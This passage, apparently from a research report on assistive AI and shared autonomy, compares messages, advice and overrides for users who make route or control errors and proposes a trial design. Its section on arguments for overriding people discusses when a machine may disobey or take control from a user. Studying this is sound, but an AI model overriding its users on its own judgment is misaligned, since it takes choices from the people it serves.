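An assistant that knows the target can help both operators by working out the five-move route and moving the cart up, whichever button they pressed. Replacement therefore depends less on the diagnosis than translation does, but it depends entirely on the assistant having the right goal. If the operator wants a parcel at the end of the alley, this assistant moves the cart away from it, whereas correct translation would take either operator there.

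### Inferring the goal and taking over

Shared autonomy systems usually infer the goal from the same commands that they correct. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, analyse a popular version. It starts with a list of possible goals and the best policy for each. After each command $u_t$, it updates the probability of every goal $g$, typically by assuming softmax choice, and takes the action with the highest expected value in the current state $x_t$:

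$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{g}p(g\mid u_0,\dots,u_t)\,Q_g(x_t,a)$$

The command serves only as evidence about the goal, and the machine never carries it out directly.

Suppose the cart's assistant initially assigns equal probability to the target and the parcel, and $\beta=1$ per move. Pressing "right" adds two moves for someone who wants the target, and pressing "up" adds two for someone who wants the parcel. One press of "right" multiplies the odds of the parcel by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which makes the parcel 88% likely, so the system drives into the alley. A second press makes the parcel 98% likely. Neither operator wants the parcel, but the system has no term for a misunderstood button or a short plan, so it treats both errors as evidence of a different goal.

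*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a copilot that works without the list of goals and the model of the user. The copilot is a neural network that learns the long-run value of each action by trial and error, from the state, the user's input and a reward. Part of the reward, such as a penalty for speed, is fixed in advance. The rest is a signal at the end of each attempt that shows whether the attempt succeeded.

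The copilot discards every action whose value is too far below the best action's, then takes the remaining action closest to the user's input. A tolerance $\alpha$ sets how far below is allowed. At $\alpha=0$ only the best action passes, and at $\alpha=1$ the user has full control. At $\alpha=0.6$, an action passes if its value is at least 40% of the way from the worst action's value to the best action's. Because these values include later consequences, the copilot can reject a short-sighted input that translation would let through.

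In the Lunar Lander game, the copilot could not see the landing site and had to infer its location from the pilot's inputs. Alone, it landed there in 3% of episodes. A simulated pilot with slow reactions landed in 15% of episodes and crashed in 75%. Together they landed in 29% and crashed in 19%.

Another simulated pilot ignored gravity and never fired the main engine. A copilot trained with this pilot landed successfully with it in 46% of test episodes, compared with 0% for a copilot trained with the slow pilot and 10% for one trained with a pilot that sometimes pressed the wrong key. The best tolerance was 0 for the pilot that ignored gravity, so its inputs were useful only for indicating the landing site, and about 0.5 for the other two pilots. The right amount of control for the copilot to take therefore depended on the kind of error, even though the copilot never diagnosed it.

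Twelve people then played 30 episodes with the copilot and 30 without. They landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less with it, although some found it too aggressive in steadying the craft. In another trial, four people had to land a real drone on a pad with its camera facing a particular object. The copilot could land the drone but wasn't told which object to face, so people turned the drone towards the object and left the landing to the copilot.

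### When the user changes their mind

A system that adds up evidence about the user's goal adapts slowly when that goal changes. Aronson and Short show that a user who switches goals has to put as much effort into the new goal as they put into the old one before the system follows. If each press provides the same amount of evidence, a hundred presses towards the parcel take a hundred to undo. Short-sighted users are especially likely to have this problem because they change direction whenever a plan turns out badly.

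Aronson and Short suggest letting old evidence fade:

$$\ell_t=k\,\ell_{t-1}+v_t$$

Here $\ell_t$ holds the logarithm of each goal's probability, $v_t$ is the evidence from the latest command and $k$ lies between 0 and 1. With $k=0.9$, five opposite presses undo ten, and seven undo a hundred. But good evidence also fades, so a user who pauses may have to signal the same goal again.

The same analysis shows that there are some actions the user cannot make the system take. The system only takes actions that are best for some mixture of the goals on its list. In open space, it therefore heads for the region between the listed goals, whatever the user does. If the list contains two cups, that region is the line between them, and a user who wants a spoon off to one side cannot steer the arm to it. Within the region, the user's commands shift the invisible point the arm moves towards, which Aronson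 and Short compare to driving a car using only the cruise control. Their results are mathematical, and they leave testing the fading rule to user studies.

A user can correct a robot's wrong guess about their goal sooner if they can see it. The robot in *Legible Shared Autonomy* chooses movements that would be likely if the user wanted the goal it has inferred and unlikely if they wanted the closest alternative. When two objects lie in almost the same direction, it swings out to one side early. In a simulation with 20 people, the program paused halfway through each attempt and asked which object the robot had inferred. People answered correctly in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, hardly better than guessing, and in 96% with moderately expressive movement.

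When fifteen people then used a real robot arm, the expressive movement reduced their control effort by 27% but made the task 12% slower. In the simulation, some people found the most expressive setting too assertive. Neither study tested a robot that was confident and wrong, and the paper warns that such a robot might be harder to resist. The movement shows only the robot's estimate of the goal, so an operator who has confused two buttons would see that the robot is heading for the wrong object but not why.

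### How people respond to losing control

A common way of blending is to take a weighted average of the two commands:

$$a_{\text{output}}=w\,a_{\text{robot}}+(1-w)\,a_{\text{user}}$$

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, varied $w$ while 24 people steered a robot arm towards an object with a joystick. As $w$ rose, the arm took shorter paths, but people felt less in control of it. The robot always had the right goal, so bad inference doesn't explain why they felt less in control.

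Collier and colleagues draw on a theory that people feel in control when the outcome of an action matches what they expected. This may explain why players in the Lunar Lander study felt more strongly that the craft did what they intended when the machine translated their inputs. Translation brings the outcome closer to the user's expectation, whereas blending moves it away whenever the robot's chosen action differs from the user's.

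When people could set $w$ themselves with a dial, they left it at or near the starting value of one half in 54% of trials, and chose nearly full robot control in 20%. The starting value may have influenced their choices. The participants came from a university pool, and Collier and colleagues caution that people with disabilities may experience control differently. They cite a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries were more satisfied with manual control than with full automation, even though automation took less effort.

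Blocking can be less intrusive, since a safety filter leaves the user's input alone unless it would lead to danger. *Safety with Agency* (Sumner, DeCastro and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter that makes small, smooth changes to a driver's inputs in a racing simulator. Compared with no assistance, it improved safety and satisfaction without reducing the drivers' sense of control. Drivers preferred it to a conventional filter, which tends to make abrupt corrections at the last moment. Such a filter works the same way for a driver who misjudges the tyres' grip and for one who looks too few corners ahead, since neither wants to crash.

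Recent studies of feedback to drivers show the limits of informing people instead of overriding their actions. Picco, Stuiver and colleagues (2025), in *Information, assessment, or decision*, gave drivers in a simulator either plain information about their speed and distance from the car ahead, an assessment of that information, or a decision based on it. Feedback had a limited effect overall, but giving drivers a decision improved their behaviour. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), a study of alarms in automated driving, one participant said continuous beeping made them indifferent to the warning.

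People are still warier of AI that acts for them than of AI that advises them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants considered the same six situations with an AI adviser and with an AI agent, and were significantly more likely to refuse any AI help when the AI would act for them. People also differ on when they want help. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) compared help that came when people pressed a button with help that came automatically. Some people with the button wanted the system to step in when they were struggling, and one person with automatic help would have preferred a button.

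None of these studies compared messages with overrides among people with the same known error. They show how people feel about losing control, and the racing study shows that a good filter makes driving safer, but none shows whether a driver with a false belief about grip would have done better with an explanation.

### When the human can override the machine

Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, reverse the usual arrangement by letting the human override the machine. They study centaurs, in which a human and a machine act together as one decision-maker. The machine proposes an action, and the human either accepts it or replaces it with another. The human and the machine may have different models of the task, and either may be wrong. Çelikok and colleagues require that the arrangement never take an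 option away from the human.

Overriding takes effort, which the model represents as a cost $c_h$. The simulated human expects the machine to agree with them from the next step onwards, and overrides the proposal $a_m$ if

$$V_h(b)-Q_h(b,a_m)>c_h$$

where $b$ is what the human believes about the present state, $V_h$ is the value of the action the human thinks best and $Q_h$ is the value they assign to the machine's proposal.

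Suppose that users A and B travel in a self-driving vehicle that proposes the long route. A thinks the short route would save 3 minutes, and B thinks it would save 4. If taking over is as much trouble as 3.5 minutes of travel, A lets the vehicle carry on and B overrides it. The same reluctance also lets the machine's mistakes stand. A well-informed passenger will accept any wrong turn that is less trouble than taking over, so a designer who makes overriding harder gets more of the machine's proposals accepted, good or bad.

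In one simulation, moves on a grid failed 10% of the time, but the human believed that straight moves failed 55% of the time and diagonal moves always failed. The machine had the true rates, but it had to infer what the human believed and how reluctant they were to override the machine. It did so from the human's overrides in about ten steps. After that, it did better than the human alone or a machine that ignored the human's reactions, because it had learned where the human would not override a diagonal move.

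Çelikok and colleagues then swapped the two models, so that the machine had the false belief. A machine that ignored the human's reactions did very badly because the human kept overriding it. A machine that learned from overrides came close to the human's performance.

In both cases, the machine learned to predict what the human would override and avoid it, without finding out whose model was right. The simulations could score the result in the true environment, but an assistant in use has only the overrides, and frequent overrides may mean that either the human or the assistant is wrong. If the human was wrong but kept overriding, the machine would learn to go along with the error.

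A machine can also learn from overrides about a user's tastes, where there is less room for either side to be wrong. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), an automated driving function adjusted itself after drivers used the pedals or changed the set speed. Drivers intervened significantly less afterwards, though they still intervened after two rounds of adjustment.

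Disagreement about the present state is harder to resolve. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that collects good rocks and can test them from a distance. The machine's model correctly treats the sensor as accurate, but the human thinks it is poor and wants to drive up to every rock. After a distant test, the machine may assign a high probability to a rock being good, while the human has hardly changed their mind and still won't let the rover collect it. The machine could repeat the test until the human agreed, but this could take longer than visiting every rock. In this model, the machine can influence the human's beliefs only through its actions. A machine that could also show the human the sensor's record of past errors might resolve the disagreement quickly.

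### Arguments for and against overriding people

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives a formal argument for sometimes disobeying. A human gives orders to a robot that wants the same outcome but doesn't know exactly what the human cares about. The robot estimates this from all the orders so far and does what is best according to that estimate. If the human sometimes gives a bad order by chance, the robot can infer the goal from the good orders and ignore the bad one. Milli and colleagues prove that an ideal robot of this kind never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that always obeying is best only if the human never makes a mistake.

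The proof assumes that the robot has an accurate model of the human. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that didn't know about some of the things the human cared about could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant things obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. The researchers therefore recommend modeling too many of the things people might care about rather than too few.

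They also propose a check in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and calculates how many of them its own method would have followed if each had been the first. If the method would not have followed nearly all of them, the robot is probably failing to account for something that matters to the human and should keep obeying.

But Milli and colleagues model a human who makes random errors, and the errors of A and B aren't random. Both order the short route on more than half of all mornings, so a robot that considers only two possible motives, saving time and passing the gate, will conclude that they like passing the gate and will obey. If it instead assumes that everyone wants to save time, it will send them down the long route, which is right for A and B but wrong for the user who is buying bread beside the gate. Allowing for both motives protects the bread buyer but doesn't help A and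 B. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people's errors are not random noise and leave other kinds of error to later work.

The case against paternalism (interfering with a person's choice for their own good) doesn't depend on a model of why people make mistakes. People usually know more about their own aims than an observer does. Many value making their own decisions, even when some turn out badly. A user who never sees the result of their own choice can't learn from it.

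John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) allows an exception. If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the crossing is only risky, the bystander should warn them and let them decide. The exception applies when someone has a false belief and there is no time to correct it, as with a pilot who underestimates inertia just above the ground. It doesn't justify overriding A, who has all morning to hear the odds.

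The harder case is when A has been warned but doesn't believe the warning. The argument for overriding is that A still wants to arrive early and the long route serves that wish. The argument against is that the assistant might be the one with the wrong odds, and that a loss of 14 minutes is too small to justify taking the choice away. The case for overriding is stronger when the loss is large and irreversible and the assistant has strong evidence for its own model, as when the novice cook puts a whole egg in the microwave.

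B can read the worked-out comparison in a second and choose the long route without an override. So although the override probably does only what B would choose after finishing the calculation, overriding a bounded planner needs a further reason, such as a decision that must be made too fast for anyone to read advice.

Some people ask to be overridden. Çelikok and colleagues adapt the earlier example of the walker and the doughnut shop. Their passenger asks a self-driving car for the nearest vegan restaurant, but will take the wheel if the car passes the doughnut shop. Locking the controls would honour the original request but trap a passenger who had really changed their mind. In the simulation, when the passenger found taking over moderately troublesome, the car learned to take a route two steps longer that avoided the shop. The passenger could have taken over at any point but let the car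 continue.

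## Choosing help under an uncertain diagnosis and checking it

An assistant often has to choose between a message, a recommendation and an override before it knows why the user makes the mistake. It can still work out the loss each kind of help would cause each kind of user, and weight each loss by how likely it thinks the user is to be of that kind.

### The gate trip as a decision

The choice model is the same as before ($\beta=0.5$ per minute, and a random route on one morning in ten). Once A accepts the odds, A takes the short route with probability 0.051. That route takes 14 minutes longer on average than the other route's 14 minutes, so A's trips average 14 + 0.051 × 14 = 14.7 minutes. The odds don't change B's choices. B still takes the short route with probability 0.843 and averages 14 + 0.843 × 14 = 25.8 minutes.

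For the comparison, suppose that B accepts it with probability 0.9 and A with probability 0.2, and that anyone who refuses it takes the short route. A then averages 25.2 minutes (0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 28), and B averages 15.4. Nobody has measured these acceptance rates. De Peuter and Kaski's acceptance rule gave 18% for A and 99.9% for B, and B's rate is set lower here to allow for some ordinary stubbornness.

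An override always takes 14 minutes, plus a penalty $k$, in minutes, for taking the choice away.

| Help, for one trip | User A | User B | Average if A and B are equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.0 | 25.8 | 25.4 |
| The gate's odds | 14.7 | 25.8 | 20.3 |
| The worked-out comparison | 25.2 | 15.4 | 20.3 |
| Override | 14 + $k$ | 14 + $k$ | 14 + $k$ |

Giving either message to the wrong user has about the same effect as saying nothing. If $p$ is the assistant's probability that the user is A, stating the odds leads to an average of $25.8-11.1p$ minutes, and giving the comparison leads to an average of $15.4+9.8p$. These averages are equal when $p$ is about 0.5, so the assistant should state the odds if A is more likely than B and give the comparison otherwise.

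With $p$ near 0.5, overriding is better than either message if $k$ is below about 6 minutes. If the assistant knows the cause, the right message lowers the average to 14.7 or 15.4, and overriding is better only if $k$ is below about 1. A poor diagnosis therefore makes overriding look better than it is. With $k=3$, for example, an assistant that follows this table would override anyone whose probability of being A is between 16% and 79%, though most of them would have responded well to the right one-sentence message.

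The penalty also has to cover the chance that the assistant is wrong about the user's goal. If the user needs bread from beside the gate one morning in ten, and going without it is as bad as 30 minutes of walking, the override adds a loss equal to 3 minutes of walking on average.

The 50% threshold depends on A believing the odds. If A is equally likely to believe or dismiss them, A averages 19.9 minutes after hearing them, and the comparison is the better choice unless A is more than about 66% likely.

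### When a diagnosis is worth its cost

The assistant could also say, "The gate is open one day in ten, so the short route averages 28 minutes against 14." This gives A the fact and B the result that each needs. If each responds to that part as before, A averages 14.7 minutes and B 15.4, the same as if the assistant had known the cause. The override then beats the message only if $k$ is below about 1, however uncertain the diagnosis is. When the user is making one trip and has time to read a sentence, a builder doesn't need to estimate the user's beliefs or planning budget.

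A diagnosis is worth more when the assistant has room for only one of the two halves. If A and B are equally likely, knowing the cause saves about 5 minutes on the trip (15.1 instead of 20.3). If the assistant is already 90% sure that the user is A, knowing the cause saves only about 1 minute. A question that takes the user two minutes to answer is therefore worth asking only in the first case.

Time was this short in the drone-monitoring study by Das and colleagues. With the complete assistant, which announced every problem in full, 29.9% of problems arose without a briefing or an alert, compared with 2.9% with the selective one. People caught 47.3% of the problems that arose late in a round with the complete assistant and 89.5% with the selective one. They also rated the selective assistant helpful in more rounds (92.9% against 83.8%), and their ratings of the complete assistant fell as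 the session went on.

The same study found that people missed more problems when an alert left them to work out what it referred to. When an alert named the drone and the problem, people found the problem 97.3% of the time. When the wording was vaguer, they found each problem it could refer to 88.8% of the time if there was one such problem, 82.4% if there were two and 72.7% if there were three. So shortening a message can make people miss problems even when the assistant knows exactly what each person has been told.

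A diagnosis can also pay when the help has to last. Suppose the user makes the trip ten times. A needs to hear the odds once, while B needs the comparison every morning. These are the total minutes for ten trips:

| Plan | User A | User B | Average if equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The odds, once | 147 | 258 | 203 |
| The comparison, every morning | 252 | 154 | 203 |
| The odds first, then the comparison every morning after the user's first short trip | 147 | 166 | 157 |
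| Odds and comparison together, once | 147 | 248 | 197 |
| Odds and comparison together, every morning | 147 | 154 | 151 |

The third plan uses only short messages and starts with no diagnosis. It loses about 12 minutes with B, because B usually has to make the mistake once before the assistant switches. On average, it saves about 46 minutes compared with either short message alone. The table's second row probably overstates A's losses, since a real A would probably notice long before the tenth trip that the gate is hardly ever open.

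The last plan is the quickest, but it makes A read nine messages that A doesn't need. An assistant could avoid this by giving the full message on the first morning, staying silent on the second and watching. If the user is B, the silent morning costs 10.4 minutes on average. With A and B equally likely, ten trips are too few to make this worthwhile unless reading a message takes about a minute. Over 250 trips it is worthwhile if reading takes more than about two and a half seconds. (Both figures ignore mornings on which a random choice misleads the assistant.)

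This approach needs a starting value for $p$, but there is little evidence to base one on. In the recordings of people thinking aloud while playing unfamiliar games, Liu and colleagues found that players took an average of 95 more actions to finish a level after recognising all its main rules, while AI agents with supporting software took 49. Some of those actions were needed to finish, but the gap suggests that people who know the rules still have a lot of planning to do, or plan less efficiently. Since the same players were also slow to recognise the rules, an assistant for beginners shouldn't start nearly certain of either cause. The players also said on 57 occasions that they had not worked out the level's goal, and an assistant choosing only between A and B doesn't account for those users.

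### An assistant for users who forget

A forgetful user doesn't fit either column of these tables. Zhu and colleagues studied this case using only simulated users, who know the rules and are good at planning but have false or uncertain beliefs about the current state because they forget.

The task is a small T-shaped maze. The user starts in a hallway. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the user has to go to the matching object at one of the two ends at the top. The user sees only the squares next to them, and earns more for arriving sooner and nothing for choosing the wrong end. At every step, each remembered sighting of the object is replaced with a default value with probability $\theta$. The user then forms beliefs from the record that is left.

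With $\theta=0.4$, a single sighting survives three rounds of forgetting with probability 0.6³, or 22%. If the user looks three times in a row, and the sightings have been through three, four and five rounds, the chance that at least one survives is 37%. So a forgetful user has good reason to linger in the room, and a simulated user with $\theta=0.4$ learned to do so. With $\theta=0.7$, the user set off, seemed to forget, and went back down to check. With $\theta=1$, the user didn't visit the room and picked an end at random. An observer who didn't know about the forgetting could easily conclude that this last user had never learned the rules or wasn't thinking ahead.

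The assistant estimates $\theta$ from the user's movements. It can't do this by simple counting, because it can't see what the user remembers, and one lost memory changes what the user believes about everything that followed. Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter, which keeps a set of guesses about $\theta$ and, for each of these, a set of guesses about what the user currently remembers. After each move, the program does the following:

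1. It applies one round of forgetting to every guessed memory, at the rate that belongs to it, and adds what the user has just seen.
2. It works out what a user with that memory would believe.
3. It computes the probability $L_{ij}$ that such a user would make the observed move, where $i$ numbers the guessed rates and $j$ the guessed memories.
4. It raises the weight of the guesses that predicted the move and lowers the rest.

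The weight of each rate then becomes

$$w_i\leftarrow\frac{w_i\sum_j w_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}w_{i'}\sum_j w_{i'j}L_{i'j}}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of memory $j$ under rate $i$. A trip back down to look at the object again makes little sense for a user with a perfect memory and is typical at $\theta=0.7$, so a single such move shifts the weights a lot. An exact calculation would have to consider every possible sequence of memories, and the number of these explodes with time. The cost of the filter's update grows only in proportion to the length of the record and the number of guesses.

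After 100 steps, the average estimate was off by 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, which is two or three trips through the maze. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the estimate wavered between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while because users with these rates often move alike.

The assistant then chooses between doing nothing, which is free, reminding the user of something they saw, which has a small cost, and recommending the next move, which costs more. It knows where the goal is but not what the user remembers. By trial and error, it learned a policy that depends on the forgetting rate:

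| Forgetting rate $\theta$ | What the assistant learned to do |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.3 | Rarely intervene |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Give many more reminders, and some action advice |
| 0.9 to 1 | Rely more on action advice, since the user would forget a reminder at once |

It also learned when to offer help, which it did mostly late in a trip, just before the user had to choose an end.

This is the clearest demonstration so far of an assistant using a diagnosis to choose the kind of help, but it depends on favorable assumptions. The simulated users forgot in exactly the way the assistant's model described, and the assistant knew the maze. Each user also behaved as well as anyone with that memory could, including by allowing for their own forgetfulness. A person who overrates their memory would look once and set off, so they would at first seem to have a good memory. The results show which help the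 assistant chose, but there is no comparison of how often users succeeded with that help and with an alternative such as reminders for everyone.

The switch from reminders to advice also depends on how the simulated users respond. They always believe a reminder, but they follow advice only when they are unsure what to do. A user who has forgotten the object is unsure at the junction and so takes the advice, whereas User A is sure what to do but wrong. An assistant trained on these forgetful users would correctly expect A to refuse advice, but it would have nothing better to offer, because it can only supply facts that the user has already seen.

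### What the wrong user model costs

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, measured what happens when an assistant is wrong about how a user makes choices. In a multi-armed bandit, a player faces options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines, and has to find the best one by trying them. In the assistive version, the user asks for an option and the assistant decides which one to carry out. Only the user sees the payoff, so the assistant has to infer the best option from the user's requests.

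A robot might assume that the user already knows the best option and sometimes picks another by accident. If so, carrying out the user's most requested option is a good policy, and the robot makes only a limited number of mistakes however long the game lasts. The policy can fail if the user is still learning. For example, one option might be known to pay half the time, while the other pays 70% of the time but the user doesn't know that yet. If the first few tries of the better option fail, a user who always picks the option with the best results so far returns to the known one. That option then makes up a growing majority of requests, so the robot carries it out too. With some positive probability, neither ever tries the better option again, and they lose 0.2 of a payoff per round on average from then on.

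Such an assistant would make the trip longer on average for users A and B. Each takes the short route on most mornings, so the robot would take it every morning, and the trip would average 28 minutes, compared with 25.0 for A and 25.8 for B without help.

In the simulations, users chose among four options for 50 rounds, using one of several learning strategies. Chan and colleagues trained a robot to assist each kind of user and then paired it with the others. The table shows how much the robot changed the user's total payoff, where each success counts as 1:

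| How the user really chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the user already knows the best option | Robot assumes the user picks the best so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Stays after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Tries options in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
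| Favours options that are promising but uncertain | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Near-optimal learner | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |
| Already knows the best, with 10% random choices | +1.46 | +1.46 | +0.24 |

When the robots assumed that the user already knew the payoffs, four of the five learners did worse than they would have alone. The robots were also overconfident. After only five requests, their payoff estimates were worse than no estimate for three of the five learners.

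The last column is encouraging for a builder who can't identify each user exactly. A robot that assumed the user picks the best option so far helped every learner except the near-optimal one, and even a robot with the right model of that learner harmed it slightly, because the training was imperfect. But a robot trained on the near-optimal learner made five of the six kinds of user worse off. Assuming too much skill did more harm here than assuming too little, as it also did when Shah and colleagues assumed a perfect planner. These users were also simulated, and their strategies are much simpler than a person's.

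Users' results without help were a poor guide to how well they did with an assistant. A user who repeats a choice after a success and switches after a failure does badly alone, because they leave the best option whenever it fails. But each of their requests shows the robot whether the last try succeeded. With a robot that used this information, the user earned 3.5 fewer payoffs over the game than a perfectly informed player, close to the best unaided learner's shortfall of 3.2. Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, found something similar with real people who received suggestions from different AI agents. An agent slightly better than the person could greatly improve their performance, while an equally good one could make it much worse. In some settings, a weaker agent even led to better team performance.

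*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that, when an assistant infers a person's goal, someone could construct a tiny bias in the person's behaviour that throws the inferred goal off by any amount. But Hong and Bhatia also identify assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the goal grows at most in proportion to the error in the assistant's model of the person, so improving the model reliably helps. The first result is a worst case. A more common danger in practice is a model of the wrong kind, like the softmax model that Chan and colleagues applied in simulations of short-sighted people.

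### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

An assistant can discover that its model of the user is wrong by continuing to watch what the user does. Suppose it was 90% sure that the user was A and stated the odds, but the user took the short route anyway. If B is the only alternative, the probability of B should rise to about 65% after one such trip and about 97% after two. But there are always other alternatives, so the assistant should respond to a repeated error by running a test that could point to any of them.

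| Sign | Likely causes | Next test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user has heard the fact and repeats the error | The user didn't believe it, stops planning too early, or has another reason for the choice | Ask how often the gate is open and how long the short route takes. "95%" means disbelief. "10%" and "10 minutes" mean that planning stops early. "10%" and "28 minutes" point to another reason. |
| The error stops after a message and then returns | The user forgot the fact, or the message only made them think of the gate that day | Ask for the fact before repeating it. Someone who can't recall it needs a reminder, and someone who can needs the worked-out result. |
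| The user refuses good advice | A false belief contradicts it, it takes too much work to check, or the goal is wrong | Give the fact behind the advice, then offer a smaller change, then ask what the user would lose by accepting. |
| The user fights the controls | The machine has the wrong goal, or the user has learned how the controls really work and the correction is out of date | Ask for the goal. Where it is safe, return full control for a while and fit the internal model again. |
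| Gains vanish when the help stops | The help did the user's planning, or hid a false belief without correcting it | Set an unaided trip with the gate near the start. An error there points to a false belief, and success points to short planning. |

The last row isn't always a sign of a mistake. If the assistant knowingly gives B the comparison each morning, it should expect B to return to the short route without it. This result casts doubt on the diagnosis only if the assistant thought it had corrected a belief.

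### A trial that would show whether the help works

Good results during assistance can't show whether the assistant has corrected the cause of a user's mistakes, since overriding the user's decisions would also produce good results. A trial therefore needs periods without help before and after the assistance. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) provides a useful model for such a trial. Participants had to decide which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person, given that person's goals and health. Each question depended on one of four concepts, such as safety or intensity.

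In the first study, 142 people answered 33 questions. They took a short test without help, then two blocks of 12 questions with help, each followed by another unaided test. Within a block, all questions on a concept came under the same condition: no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request. This let the researchers link later unaided answers about a concept to the help people had received on it. The researchers made the AI give wrong answers on a quarter of the assisted questions. Without such errors, a trial can't show whether people would refuse bad advice.

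From these data, a program learned which kind of help to give in which situation. It rewarded a mixture of correct answers now and correct unaided answers later:

$$r=(1-\lambda)\,p+\lambda\,d$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the current answer is right, $d$ is 1 if the later unaided answer on the same concept is right, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The program's inputs were the concept, whether the AI was right, how much the person seemed to know, and whether they liked mentally demanding tasks.

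Two further studies, with 316 and 964 people, tested the learned policies. The policies that aimed at immediate accuracy reliably improved it. The policies that aimed at learning raised scores on unaided questions only in the smaller study, and only among people who don't enjoy demanding tasks. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this partly to a weak signal and partly to the lack of any kind of help that dependably improves learning. The first study's tests were indeed short, with one question per concept.

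This method represents what people know by how often they have been right, and does not model why they make mistakes. With enough data, a program could learn which help works without any theory of the user, which makes the method a serious alternative to the others in this report. But the data have to come from people with the same mixture of errors as future users, and two people with the same record of mistakes, like A and B, will get the same help even if one has a false belief and the other is short of time.

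A trial that tests the diagnosis itself could assign people at random to four groups:

1. No help.
2. The fact and the worked-out result together, for everyone.
3. Help chosen by the assistant's diagnosis of that person.
4. Help chosen by the diagnosis of another participant, picked at random.

The fourth group gets the same mixture of help as the third, so any difference between them comes from matching the help to the person. Help based on a diagnosis also has to produce better results than the second group's help, and the experimenter should compare them both with plenty of reading time and with very little. Each person should stay in one group throughout, because an experimenter can't take back a fact once someone has heard it. The Lunar Lander study didn't have this problem, so each player could try the game with and without assistance.

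Each participant would do an unaided block, an assisted block, a second unaided block straight afterwards, and a third unaided block about a week later. The unaided blocks need new tasks, which the Overcooked study of SENSEI, the system that corrects misconceptions, didn't include. Some tasks should use the same rules in a new place, such as a different destination beyond the same gate. A person who no longer holds the false belief will do well on these. Other tasks should have different rules, stated in advance, that matter only several steps ahead. Only a person who has learned to plan further will improve on these. Remembering that the long route is quicker won't help with either kind of task.

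The main result should be the time people lose on the new unaided tasks. The experimenter should also record the time they lose during assistance, including time spent reading, and how often they accept wrong advice. Asking people what they believe is also worthwhile, because in the drone study people acted better with the selective assistant but their beliefs were no more accurate.

If the third group does no better than the fourth, the assistant's diagnosis isn't helping. If the third group does better than the fourth but no better than the second, the diagnosis is sound, but the builder can drop it and give everyone both parts of the message.
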